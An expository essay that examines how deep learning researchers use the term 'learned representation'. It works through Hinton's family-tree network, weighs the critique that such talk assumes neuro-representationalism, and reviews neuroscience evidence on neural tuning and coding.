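# Representation-learning claims in deep learning and the neuro-representationalist assumption behind them

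## What deep learning means by a learned representation

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units. Training changes the connections between these units until the network turns inputs, such as photographs or text, into the outputs its makers want. Researchers usually say that a trained network has discovered representations of its data, learned features, or built a model of the world behind the data. "Representation" has a plain technical use here, but philosophers and psychologists also use the word for maps, beliefs and perceptions, which are about something and can be wrong about it. Some critics think this way of talking brings in neuro-representationalism, the view that the brain learns symbols for the entities of science and that people experience only the brain's model of them. To judge that criticism,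 we need to know what the researchers mean by a representation, starting with the arithmetic involved.

### Weights, activations and embeddings

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the basic kind of network and the training method that the field still uses. The network has input units at the bottom, output units at the top, and any number of layers between them. Each connection from a lower unit i to a higher unit j has a weight wⱼᵢ, a number that sets how strongly and in which direction i affects j. Unit j multiplies the output of each unit that feeds it by the connection's weight and adds up the results, xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ, together with a constant called its bias. The function yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)) then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, called the unit's activation. The units in the middle layers are called hidden units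 because the task specifies only the inputs and the desired outputs.

Training starts from small random weights. For each example, the trainer compares the activations y of the output units with the desired values d. The error is E = ½Σ(y − d)², summed over output units and examples. Every weight then changes by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where ε sets the size of the step. Back-propagation efficiently computes ∂E/∂w for all the weights at once by applying the chain rule from the top layer downwards. For a weight into an output unit, the derivative is (yⱼ − dⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) · yᵢ, which is the error times the slope of the squeezing function times the activation of the sending unit. If an output unit gives 0.9 where the answer should be 0, and the sending unit's activation is 0.5, the derivative is 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.04. With a step size of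 0.1, the weight falls by 0.004. A hidden unit has no desired value of its own, so its derivative is computed from those of the units above it: ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ)wⱼᵢ.

In the 1986 paper, for example, this procedure trained a small network to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so hidden units are necessary. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network solved the task with two hidden units. For each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out and both hidden units stayed off. Any other row turned on one of the hidden units, which suppressed the output.

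After training, the weights in this network stay the same for every row, but the activations depend on the row. An embedding is the list of activations at one chosen layer for one input, and engineers often extract it to use as input for another task. Loose talk about what a network "contains" often fails to distinguish the fixed weights from the activations and embeddings that the network produces for a particular input.

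### The family-tree network

Rumelhart and his co-authors also reported a network that learned facts about two invented families, which *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes more fully. One family is English and the other Italian. Each has twelve members, and the two family trees have the same shape. Each fact is a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as Colin, "aunt" and the name of one of his aunts. There are twelve relationships, including father, mother, nephew and niece, and the two trees yield 104 triples. The network receives the first person and the relationship and has to switch on the output unit for the second person, or for both people when there are two correct answers, as with Colin's aunts.

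Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships has its own input unit, so every pair of people is equally similar in this code. Hinton chose it to remove any cue that might have suggested the right features. The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Those twelve feed a central layer of twelve units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the 24 outputs. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the triples, the network answered all 100 correctly.

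Only one person unit is on at a time, so for each hidden unit in the first group of six, the weight from Colin's unit and the bias determine the activation for Colin. The weights therefore show how each of these hidden units sorts the 24 people. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignore that difference, so an English person and the Italian in the same position get nearly the same pattern. Unit 2 tracks generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 tracks the branch of the family. Neither the input code nor the output code contains any of this. Hinton wrote of generation that the network "discovers this for itself", by searching for features that make the regularities of the domain easy to express.

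The features the network learned depended on the questions it was trained on. None of the six units encodes the sex of the first person, which Hinton found surprising at first. He explains that every relationship term in the set already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman whether she has a niece or a nephew), so the first person's sex is redundant. By contrast, one of the six relationship units only predicts the sex of the second person. Hinton expected more pressure to encode the first person's sex if the list had included "spouse". The hidden units would then probably have been different, even with the same family trees.

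Four triples remained for testing. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that the network got all four right, because its hidden features capture "the underlying structure of the task domain". Hinton reported two runs from different random starting weights, with four correct in one and three in the other. The test is very small, but rote learning can't easily explain the results. In each test case, the correct answer had never occurred with that first person in training, while other answers had, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored those other answers. The near-mistakes are also informative: in every test case, the network showed a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the other family.

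The labels "generation" and "branch", however, came from people who looked at the weights and knew the trees. The two papers label three of the six person units and leave the other three unlabelled. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large. This may explain some of the tidiness.

### "Representation learning" becomes the name of a field

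In 1986, Rumelhart and his co-authors contrasted their new networks with the perceptron, an earlier type of network. They denied that perceptrons learn representations, because designers fixed the connections into the intermediate "feature analysers" by hand. In the new networks, the training procedure determined when a hidden unit should be active, which, they wrote, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". A learned representation was, first of all, one that nobody had designed. The term was not a claim about the brain, and both papers call back-propagation implausible as an account of how brains learn.

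The phrasing soon became broader. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton wrote that the goal of the research was to let networks "construct complex internal representations of their environment". The family-tree network's environment was a list of a hundred triples, so the word "environment" implies more than that example showed.

*Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), a review, defines representation learning as a set of methods that lets a machine take in raw data and "automatically discover the representations needed for detection or classification". Deep learning does this in several stages, each of which transforms the previous stage's output into something slightly more abstract. In the review's main example, image recognition, the first layer responds to edges at particular orientations and places, the second to arrangements of edges, the third to larger combinations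 that match parts of familiar objects, and later layers to whole objects. Previously, engineers had to write the edge-finding and part-finding steps by hand.

The review also explains what makes one internal encoding better than another for a given task. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog, in different poses can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background can look nearly identical. A classifier that only adds up evidence from pixels will group them wrongly. It needs an encoding that changes a lot between dog and wolf but hardly at all between poses. The hidden layers produce one by distorting the input space until a simple boundary can separate the categories.

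LeCun and his co-authors trace learned representations of words to Hinton's family-tree network. A network that predicts the next word receives each word as a single active unit, just as Hinton's network received Colin. Its first layer turns the word into a list of activations, called a word vector. After training on news stories, the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday are very similar, and so are those for Sweden and Norway. LeCun and his co-authors say that the learning procedure discovered the features in these vectors, as Hinton had said of generation.

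Today's large language models are much larger descendants of these word predictors, and researchers still describe them in the same vocabulary. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) observes that researchers explain the models' generality by saying that they acquire rich internal representations suited to many different tasks. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The company's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens with a comparison to the reader's brain, where most processing is hidden but a few things, such as an image or a deliberate plan, can be reported. The 1986 paper, by contrast, had warned against reading its procedure as a model of the brain.

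### Two senses of the word

Landau and Keren define a representation in machine learning as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. This engineering definition leaves open whether the encoding has a meaning and what would give it one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines representations in the more demanding philosophical sense, as components inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside it and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A representation in this sense can be wrong about what it represents, and on most accounts a thermometer reading that merely goes up and down with the weather does not qualify.

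Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing and has causes and effects inside the system, and the content is what that state represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is a river. In the family-tree network, the candidate vehicle is the activation of unit 2 and the candidate content is a person's generation. A vehicle need not be a single unit. In the symmetry network, either hidden unit can be off for an asymmetric row as long as the other is on, so only the state of the pair indicates symmetry. Williams and colleagues point out that this distinction lets us ask separately which contents a language model represents (facts about real things, say, or only patterns among words) and which internal states represent them. Machine-learning papers blur the distinction by using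 "feature" for both.

In the engineering sense, saying that layer 1 of an image network "represents edges" commits the speaker to fairly little. The layer's activations must encode the image and vary with the edges in it, and later layers must be able to use them. An experimenter can check in an afternoon whether the activations vary with edges, by showing the network images of bars at different angles and recording which units respond.

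In the philosophical sense, the same sentence also implies that some state in layer 1 has the job of indicating edges, that later layers use it as an indication of edges, and that it can be wrong. Suppose a scratch on the camera lens strongly activates one of these units. On the engineering reading, nothing has gone wrong, because the unit correctly computed its output from the pixels it received. On the philosophical reading, the unit may have misrepresented the scene by indicating an edge where no object has one, or it may have been correct, if its content was only a sharp change of brightness in the image. Someone who uses the word in this sense has to say which content the unit had, and recording more responses to more bars will not settle the matter. The sentence is also vague about which units are the vehicles of the representation, since a layer has many units and only some of them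 respond to an edge of a given slant at a given spot.

LeCun and colleagues use both senses within one paragraph of their 2015 review. They use "the representation at one level" to mean whatever activations that layer produces. Every layer has a representation in this sense, even one with random weights before any training, and training makes the representation useful. But they also write that first-layer features "represent the presence or absence of edges". Here they say what is represented, and one can be right or wrong about whether an edge is present.

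Researchers disagree about how much to read into this usage. Landau and Keren consider the engineering usage useful and well motivated, and object only when someone bases a larger claim on it. Williams and colleagues suspect that researchers call activation patterns representations because they assume the patterns do what philosophers think representations do. Each view may be right about different people. An engineer who passes an embedding from one program to another needs no theory of content, but a researcher who says that a unit stands for generation, and uses this to explain the network's answers, seems to be relying on a stronger notion of representation.

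### What "discovers" adds

Saying that a network "discovers" a representation implies that what it found was already there. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) asks whether networks uncover the true factors that generated their data or build features that happen to be useful. The paper reasons that if networks uncover real patterns, those of different designs should converge on the same ones.

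Some evidence points that way, though it is weaker than it looks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared models by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and found that agreement grows as models get larger and better. They took this as a sign that the models are approaching a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that the measurement uses "representation" in the engineering sense, while the conclusion needs the philosophical one. Models trained on large bodies of data might develop similar useful structures without any of them being about reality as such. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more room for chance correlations. After they corrected for this, many of the agreements disappeared, and those that remained were more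 local and tied to particular tasks.

The question remains open even though researchers can read and change every weight and activation in a network. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that this access does not make the analysis of representations trivial. The paper asks computer scientists to say which concept of representation they are using.

In 1986, Hinton suggested a way to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Instead of saying that a unit's activity means that a person is old, one can simply list the people for whom the unit is active. A good set of units then divides people into groups that help to express the regularities. He described the test results with similar care, writing that they showed agreement between the structure in the network and the structure "which we attribute to the domain". He would have liked to say that the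 examples implicitly contained the information about how to generalise and that the network had correctly extracted it, but he knew of no theory that would justify this.

The family trees have three generations, which the training triples never mention. After training, the activation of hidden unit 2 sorts people by generation in a way that helps the network produce right answers. Everyone in the debate can accept these facts. The question is whether it is a further finding that the network discovered a representation of generation, or whether that is a convenient way of describing them.

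## The neuro-representationalist assumption

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, think that most people who describe a network as discovering representations are relying on a theory of the mind, usually without stating it, rather than just choosing a handy description. They call this theory neuro-representationalism and treat it as a recent version of an older view, cognitivism. They define each view by the answers its supporters would give to three questions: what is the world, what is a representation, and what is the mind?

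### From cognitivism to neuro-representationalism

Cognitivism, which dates from the 1950s, models thinking on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape according to fixed rules. Whoever sets up the machine decides what the marks mean. In a machine that controls a lift, a 1 in a certain cell might mean that the doors are open. The machine responds only to the mark, but because the mark stands for the state of the doors, following the rules can keep the lift from moving while the doors are open. Cognitivists hold that the mind also works by applying rules to symbols that stand for things in an independent world.

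No engineer decides what the symbols in a mind mean, however, and Beckmann and colleagues argue that cognitivists have no good account of what connects a mental symbol to its object. Trained networks seem to provide part of the answer. Nobody assigns meanings to a network's hidden units, and the network still learns its task, so a cognitivist can suppose that training produced both the symbols and the rules for using them. A cognitivist who also takes the network as a model of the brain will conclude that brains learn their symbols too. Neuro-representationalism combines this idea with two others, one about science and one about experience.

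| Question | Cognitivism | Neuro-representationalism |
|---|---|---|
| What is the world? | A reality that exists whether or not anyone thinks about it | The physical world, consisting of the entities that science has discovered |
| What is a representation? | A symbol that stands for an entity in the world | A symbol that the brain has learned and that encodes an entity in the world |
| What is the mind? | A system that performs cognitive tasks by rule-based operations | Neural computations on the representations, plus conscious experience, whose content comes only from the representations |

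The last row contains the biggest change, since a cognitivist need not have any view about conscious experience. Beckmann and colleagues illustrate it with colour. When light of some wavelength reaches the eye, the person experiences a colour. Neuro-representationalists hold that the colour is a mental representation of the light, and that the person perceives only this representation. Beckmann and colleagues quote the psychologist Chris Frith, who wrote that what he perceives is "my brain's model of the world".

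Whether neural networks operate on symbols depends on what "symbol" means. One could object that every network runs on an ordinary computer, which works much like a Turing machine, so every network operates on symbols. Beckmann and colleagues answer that the digits in the computer don't stand for anything, because nobody chose what they stand for. Taken strictly, this answer would rule out learned symbols, since nobody chooses the meaning of a learned state. Neuro-representationalism is a more plausible target if a symbol is any separate internal item that stands for one thing and that the system combines with other items by rules. Beckmann and colleagues allow that thing to be an object, a property, a process or something else.

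### Five separate theses

The position combines claims that philosophers usually argue about one at a time. There are at least five:

- Independent world: a world exists whether or not anyone perceives it or thinks about it.
- Scientific realism: the entities that our best science names are part of that world.
- Brain encoding: the brain learns symbols that stand for those entities.
- Networks as brain models: a trained artificial network works as the brain does in the respects that matter.
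- Confined experience: people experience only the brain's model of the world.

Scientific realism implies that the world exists independently of observers, but someone can believe in such a world without being a scientific realist. For example, a physicist can regard quarks as a device for predicting instrument readings and still believe that the instruments, and the rocks outside, exist when nobody is looking.

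Brain encoding, as stated, requires the scientific entities to exist. In one weaker version, the brain has states that stand for faces, edges or approaching predators, none of which appears in a physics textbook. In another, these states are overlapping patterns of activity and not symbols. One can reject brain encoding while deferring to neuroscience on everything else. In a preprint, the philosopher Marco Facchin argues that nobody has observed structural representations (map-like or model-like structures that resemble what they represent) in neuronal activity at any scale of space or time. His target is narrower than neural encoding in general, but he argues that it is the only kind of representation that fits the mechanistic commitments of one influential movement in cognitive neuroscience.

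The thesis about networks is independent as well. The leading cognitivists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn believed in mental symbols but argued in 1988 that networks were poor models of the mind. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) treats the thesis as a supposition, asking what we would learn about human learning if current AI systems turned out to be useful models of it. He leaves psychologists and neuroscientists to find out whether they are. He lists reasons for doubt: the systems train on far more data than any person encounters, their learning algorithms have no known biological implementation, and they fail in ways that people don't.

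Confined experience is the easiest thesis to separate from the rest. Suppose that the brain does learn a model of its surroundings. A person might perceive the model, or might perceive the surroundings by means of it, as someone who reads with glasses sees the page through the lenses and doesn't normally see the lenses. A philosopher who takes the second view can accept the other four theses while denying that people experience only the model.

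This matters for the criticism of deep learning, because evidence that a researcher holds one thesis is not evidence that they hold another. Criticisms of one thesis don't carry over to another either. Even if someone proved that perception puts us in direct contact with tables and chairs, it would still be an open question whether the first layer of an image network represents edges.

### Connectionism, indirect realism and Pennartz's theory

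Neuro-representationalism is easy to confuse with three other positions. The first is connectionism, the view that cognition arises from networks of simple units whose connections change through learning. Rothschild quotes the philosopher William Bechtel's 1988 description of connectionism, which covers only the units and their connections, not which entities exist or what people experience. A connectionist can therefore accept or reject any of the theses about the world and about perception.

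Connectionists and cognitivists disagree about symbols. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin et al., 2026) reviews the best-known argument, which comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbols seem to explain this because the two thoughts use the same parts in a different order, whereas a network's connections can allow both thoughts or only one. The paper also reports the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that a Turing machine can have symbols for John, Mary and loving, but run a program that writes "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John". Symbols alone therefore don't guarantee that a system capable of one thought is capable of the other, any more than networks do.

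Beckmann and colleagues present connectionism as originally opposed to symbols that match entities one to one, and deep learning as a descendant that has returned to cognitivist concepts. But one of the connectionist works they cite, the 1986 back-propagation paper, has a title that begins "Learning representations". They also acknowledge in a footnote, following Bechtel, that connectionists from the 1980s onwards offered their models as a "subsymbolic alternative" to symbolic ones. Deep learning researchers could have inherited the word "representation" from connectionists who had already rejected symbols, so their use of it is weak evidence of a return to cognitivism.

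Indirect realists hold that we are directly aware of something in the mind, and aware of outside objects only by means of it. Philosophers defended versions of this view long before anyone knew much about neurons, and it doesn't depend on learned symbols, networks or any particular science. Neuro-representationalists share its basic idea and add an account of where the mental items come from. The colour example doesn't quite establish the shared idea, however. Hardly anyone who believes in direct perception thinks that we see photons. They think that we see tomatoes, and that light is part of how we do it, so they can agree that nobody perceives a wavelength and still hold that people perceive the tomato itself.

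The third position is Neurorepresentationalism, without the hyphen, the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz's theory of consciousness. According to *What is neurorepresentationalism?* (2022), conscious experience is a "multimodal, situational survey", an overview of one's situation that draws on several senses at once. Brain systems produce it by constructing best-guess representations of sensations that originate in the environment and the body. In this theory, experience has five hallmarks: richness across the senses, a feeling of being immersed in a situation, unity, a mixture of change and stability, and intentionality (being about something).

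Pennartz and the neuro-representationalists whom Beckmann and colleagues describe agree that experience depends on representations in the brain. But a best guess need not be a symbol of the Turing-machine kind, and Pennartz's definition doesn't require the brain to encode the entities of physics. His theory is also a scientific proposal. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a review that Pennartz co-wrote, compares it with two competitors as part of a joint project to test the theories' conflicting predictions. Neuro-representationalism, with the hyphen, is a label that critics apply to assumptions they find in other people's work. Evidence for or against Pennartz's theory would therefore not settle what deep learning researchers assume.

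### What the texts commit their authors to

Beckmann and colleagues find a cognitivist reading of networks at the start of the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, where representation learning is defined as automatic discovery. That definition means only that training produces useful encodings. The review later says that first-layer features represent edges, but these are edges in an image, and neither passage concerns the brain or conscious experience. The review assumes an independent world, as anyone who collects photographs of dogs does. The method doesn't depend on one, since it would work just as well on computer-generated pictures of animals that never existed.

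Other parts of the review count against the attribution. LeCun and colleagues say that in the logic-based tradition, a symbol's only property is being identical or non-identical to other symbols, and reasoning with symbols requires carefully chosen rules. They say neural networks use large vectors of activity instead of such symbols. They think the success of neural networks at translation "raises serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions and inference rules. In their closing paragraph, they call for new methods to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors.

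Six years later, the same three researchers returned to the contrast in *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021). They describe a logic-inspired approach, which uses hand-designed rules and symbols, and a brain-inspired one, in which networks learn representations from data. In the second approach, people use symbols to communicate, and the network converts them into vectors. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are similar, they will have similar effects on the rest of the network, so what it learns about one day carries over to the other. Bare symbols for the two days have no such similarity.

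A defender of the attribution could answer that a component of a vector is symbol-like if it stands for something. LeCun and colleagues do say that one can interpret each active component of a word vector as a separate feature of the word. This answer has some force, but it reduces "symbol" to "internal item with content", which makes brain encoding a much milder thesis that many connectionists would accept.

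The evidence is better for the thesis that networks are models of the brain. The 2015 review compares vision networks with the visual cortex and mentions that network activity can predict some of the activity in a monkey's brain. In 2021, the three authors took the behaviour of activity vectors to suggest that quick, intuitive analogy is "our primary mode of reasoning", an inference from networks to people. They don't claim that experience is limited to a model. The 2015 review says that humans and animals "discover the structure of the world by observing it", which is ordinary language rather than a theory of perception, but does describe people as observing the world.

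Beckmann and colleagues find a better example in a textbook by Buduma and colleagues (2022). The textbook explains that hidden layers often have fewer units than the input layer because the narrowing forces the network to learn a compressed encoding. Buduma and colleagues then write that our eyes receive raw pixel values, but "our brain thinks in terms of edges and contours" because its hidden layers of biological neurons force us to find better representations of what we perceive.

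The passage plainly asserts that the brain builds representations, and that it does so for the same reason as an artificial network. It takes the surroundings for granted. It at most suggests confined experience, since representations "for everything we perceive" could be representations that help us to perceive things. Scientific realism plays no part, because edges and contours are not theoretical entities of physics, and eyes don't literally receive pixel values. The lesson about hidden layers doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain. A small hidden layer limits how much detail can pass through, and a teacher could explain this with file compression. The passage is good evidence that some teachers of deep learning use a loose picture of the brain to make the mathematics vivid, but it doesn't show whether they would defend that picture if challenged.

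The last piece of evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent chooses actions, receives observations and rewards from an environment, and learns to increase its total reward. Beckmann and colleagues reproduce a picture of the agent as a brain in the world, taken from David Silver's 2015 introductory course at the AI company DeepMind. They say this analogy typically introduces the field, and that deep reinforcement learning becomes "a direct mathematical formalization" of neuro-representationalism.

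The picture suggests that the network is in the position of a brain, with a world outside it. The mathematics requires only a boundary between whatever chooses and whatever responds, with signals crossing in both directions. For a chess program, the environment is the board, the rules and an opponent. The program can receive the complete position at every move, so there is no hidden reality behind its observations, and the pieces are not entities that scientists discovered.

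Beckmann and colleagues connect the picture to experience through a world model, an internal component that mirrors the environment and lets the agent plan. They say that if one treats this model as the realm of perceived things, the key ingredient of neuro-representationalism follows. The argument depends on that condition, but they don't show that reinforcement learning researchers treat the model this way. Many systems don't even have a separate world model. Their own diagram of reinforcement learning shows a model-free system, in which the network picks actions from observations without a separate component that predicts what the environment will do.

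### Is the assumption "implicitly prevalent"?

Beckmann and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the framework is "implicitly prevalent" in the deep learning literature. They also make two stronger claims, that most deep learning research uses cognitivist concepts and that researchers interpret deep reinforcement learning almost exclusively in the neuro-representationalist way. Both are claims about proportions, but the paper contains no count to support them.

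The authors cite six works, published between 2015 and 2022, to support the claim that this concept of representation is pervasive in deep learning. The textbook and the lecture course are further examples. They don't explain how they chose these examples or report looking for papers that avoid the assumption. For the claim that some researchers read deep learning as symbolic computation, the preprint cites five works and the journal version three, and only one, by Matsuo and colleagues, is on both lists. The journal version adds the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, which is a poor choice given what it contains about symbols. Revising citations is normal, but the change suggests that the authors were illustrating an impression they already had of the field rather than surveying it.

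Much of the evidence is also ambiguous. The authors acknowledge that "representation" is often just another word for an embedding, and they cite a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues as an example. The same paper is among the six that are supposed to show neuro-representationalism in deep learning. If the technical meaning is enough to explain the word in that paper, we can't infer anything about the brain or experience from its use there.

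Later writers disagree about where deep learning got its assumptions. Eponon and colleagues partly support the attribution. They argue that deep learning implements cognitivist assumptions about internal representation, and they match embeddings with mental representations, memory networks with human memory, and attention mechanisms with human attention. But they define cognitivism broadly, as the view that the mind receives, organises, stores and retrieves information. They also describe what networks learn as statistical compressions of the training data rather than organised knowledge, which makes it very different from Turing-like symbols. Their matches show only a resemblance, since an engineer can borrow the word "attention" without adopting a theory of the mind.

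Eponon and colleagues contradict Beckmann and colleagues on reinforcement learning, tracing it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning through reward and punishment and left internal states out of the theory. In their account, the agent's parameters are numbers adjusted to produce the right actions, and don't represent knowledge in any structured sense. The two groups may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. The behaviourist description fits a model-free agent quite well but fits an agent that plans with a learned model badly. Either way, it is hard to maintain that the field has an almost universal interpretation.

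Rothschild places deep learning in another tradition, associationism, which holds that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. He thinks the success of deep learning supports a modest form of this view, because gradual, error-driven adjustment works across very different tasks. He adds that the network designs go well beyond what the classical associationists had in mind. His claims concern computational processes below the level of conscious thought, so he can take networks seriously as models of human learning without making claims about confined experience.

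A proper test of how common the assumption is would begin with a random sample of deep learning papers. Several readers would separately code each paper for the five theses and report how often they agreed. They would also check whether "activations" or "embedding" could replace "representation" without changing the argument. Since an implicit assumption may not show in the wording, they would have to examine the inferences as well. For example, a researcher who uses the responses of a network's units to predict what people will notice in a picture is using the network as a model of the brain, whether or not the paper describes it that way.

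Asking researchers directly would also help, as a survey in neighbouring fields has done. In a podcast transcript published by the neuroscience outlet The Transmitter (2025), a researcher describes a survey sent to at least a few thousand people, with about 800 responses from philosophers, psychologists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists. The survey included a yes-or-no question on whether cognition involves representation and a question on whether representations can be embodied. Its main part was a set of short descriptions of research on neural activity and a stimulus.

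A version of the survey for deep learning researchers could describe a layer whose activations vary with the edges in an image and ask whether the layer represents edges. Other vignettes could say that later layers ignore these activations, or that a scratch on the lens caused them, to test whether respondents use "represents" to mean more than "encodes". The survey would also need separate questions about the brain and about perception. If researchers said that the layer represents edges but denied that people experience only a model in their heads, that would be evidence against attributing the neuro-representationalist assumption to them.

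## Representation in neuroscience and what deep learning took from it

Researchers who say that a layer of a network represents edges are using language that neuroscientists began to use in the 1950s and 1960s, when they learned to record from single nerve cells while an animal's eyes were open or it was moving about. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a fine electrode can detect. The experimenter varies what the animal sees, or where it is, and counts the spikes. Neuroscientists call a cell tuned to a property if its spike count changes reliably with that property. Saying that the cell represents the property is a further claim, and the best-known cases support it to different degrees.

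### From spikes to representations

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the eye. Fibres of one class responded strongly when a small dark object moved about in the part of the scene that each fibre covered. They did not respond when the lights went off or when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, but they did respond when a fly-sized spot moved across the still photograph.

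The group measured how nerve fibres responded to moving shapes. They inferred that the fibres detect bugs, partly because frogs snap at small moving things and ignore food that lies still. The inference is reasonable, but they did not stimulate a fibre to see whether the frog would snap. The recordings also fit several descriptions of what the fibre detects (a fly, food, a small dark moving thing), and choosing between them requires a theory of content.

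Also in 1959, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the primary visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised cats, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Small spots of light, which work well on cells in the retina, had little effect there. A bar or edge at the right slant made a cell fire vigorously, but the same bar turned 90 degrees usually did nothing. The exact position of the bar mattered for the cells they called simple, while complex cells tolerated small shifts. To explain this, they proposed in 1962 that a simple cell adds up inputs from cells whose small round receptive fields lie along a line, and that a complex cell collects inputs from simple cells that prefer the same slant in neighbouring positions.

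The phrase "edge detector" went beyond both the measured tuning and the hypothesised wiring, because an anaesthetised cat isn't using its cells to detect anything. *Use and usability* points out that such a cell could be said to represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of visual texture. The correlation supports all three interpretations equally.

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) drew a bolder inference from place cells. They recorded from the hippocampus while rats moved freely on a platform. Of 76 units, eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a particular way. They suggested that the hippocampus works as a spatial map, an idea O'Keefe and Nadel developed into a book-length theory in 1978. Eight units are weak evidence for a map, and O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called their evidence preliminary in the paper's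 subtitle. Later studies provided better support. For example, Morris and colleagues (1982) showed that rats with hippocampal damage had trouble learning where a platform was hidden under cloudy water. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, observes that the field still has no accepted account of what makes a neural activity a representation, and that this has not held up the research.

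### Changing the judgement

A stricter test is to alter the activity and see whether the animal's judgement changes to match. The standard example comes from the middle temporal area, or MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex where most cells each respond most strongly to one direction of motion. Neighbouring cells tend to respond most to the same direction, so a weak current through one electrode affects a group of cells with similar tuning.

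Salzman, Murasugi, Britten and Newsome (1992) trained rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, while the others jumped about at random to make the judgement difficult. For each experiment, the researchers found a cluster of cells with a common preferred direction and placed the dots in the part of the scene that those cells served. The monkey moved its eyes to report whether the dots were going in the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a randomly chosen half of the trials, the researchers stimulated the cluster with a current while the monkey watched the dots.

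The stimulation had a statistically significant effect in 89 of 139 experiments. In 86 of those 89, it made the monkey choose the cells' preferred direction more often. Newsome and Paré (1988) damaged MT by injecting a toxin and found that monkeys then needed many more of the dots to move together before they could judge the direction, while their ability to see faint patterns hardly changed.

This is much better evidence than tuning alone, because it shows that the activity influences the judgement in the direction one would predict from the recordings. It also helps explain what an error in representation could be. If the dots drift down while the current stimulates cells that respond most to upward motion, and the monkey answers "up", we can naturally say that its visual system misrepresented the motion. But the experiments don't show what the monkey experienced, since a current could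 shift the decision without changing how the dots looked. The researchers detected no effect in 50 of the experiments.

### The dispute over neural codes

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that the phrase "neural code" is misleading because it suggests that spikes are messages informing the brain about objective properties of the world. His first argument is that a cell's response depends on more than the property it is supposed to encode. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes for a faint vertical bar and also for a bright tilted one. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can work out the tilt from the spike count, but the rest of the brain receives the same 20 spikes with no information about what the experimenter kept fixed.

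Brette also argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols refer to, whereas an animal has to build its knowledge from the relations between what it does and what it senses. He thinks the coding metaphor also misrepresents causation in the brain. Spikes are events that affect other cells at particular moments, in a system full of loops, but the metaphor reduces this to a one-way sequence from stimulus to code to behaviour.

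One of the 27 commentaries the journal published, *Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019), argues that the criticism works only against codes that neuroscientists read into the signals. It allows that neurons themselves might learn "modest" codes, but expects these to explain only a modest amount. *Time Is of the Essence*, a review of neural codes, defines a pattern of spikes as a code if it causally drives the brain's computation. By that definition, the MT experiments are evidence for a code, but the frog recordings alone are not.

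In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) uses the heart as a test case. Heart cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, but few people would say that they encode running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, describe neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity. Brette replies that this doesn't explain what is wrong with the heart example. He also objects to the proposal to ask what the brain, as opposed to the experimenter, can decode. He argues that decoding means turning a signal back into the original message, and the brain doesn't turn its spikes back into degrees of slant. He accepts talk of coding where there is a real communication problem, as when the eye converts light into electrical signals, but doubts that it helps with a category such as trees, which the mind may construct rather than receive.

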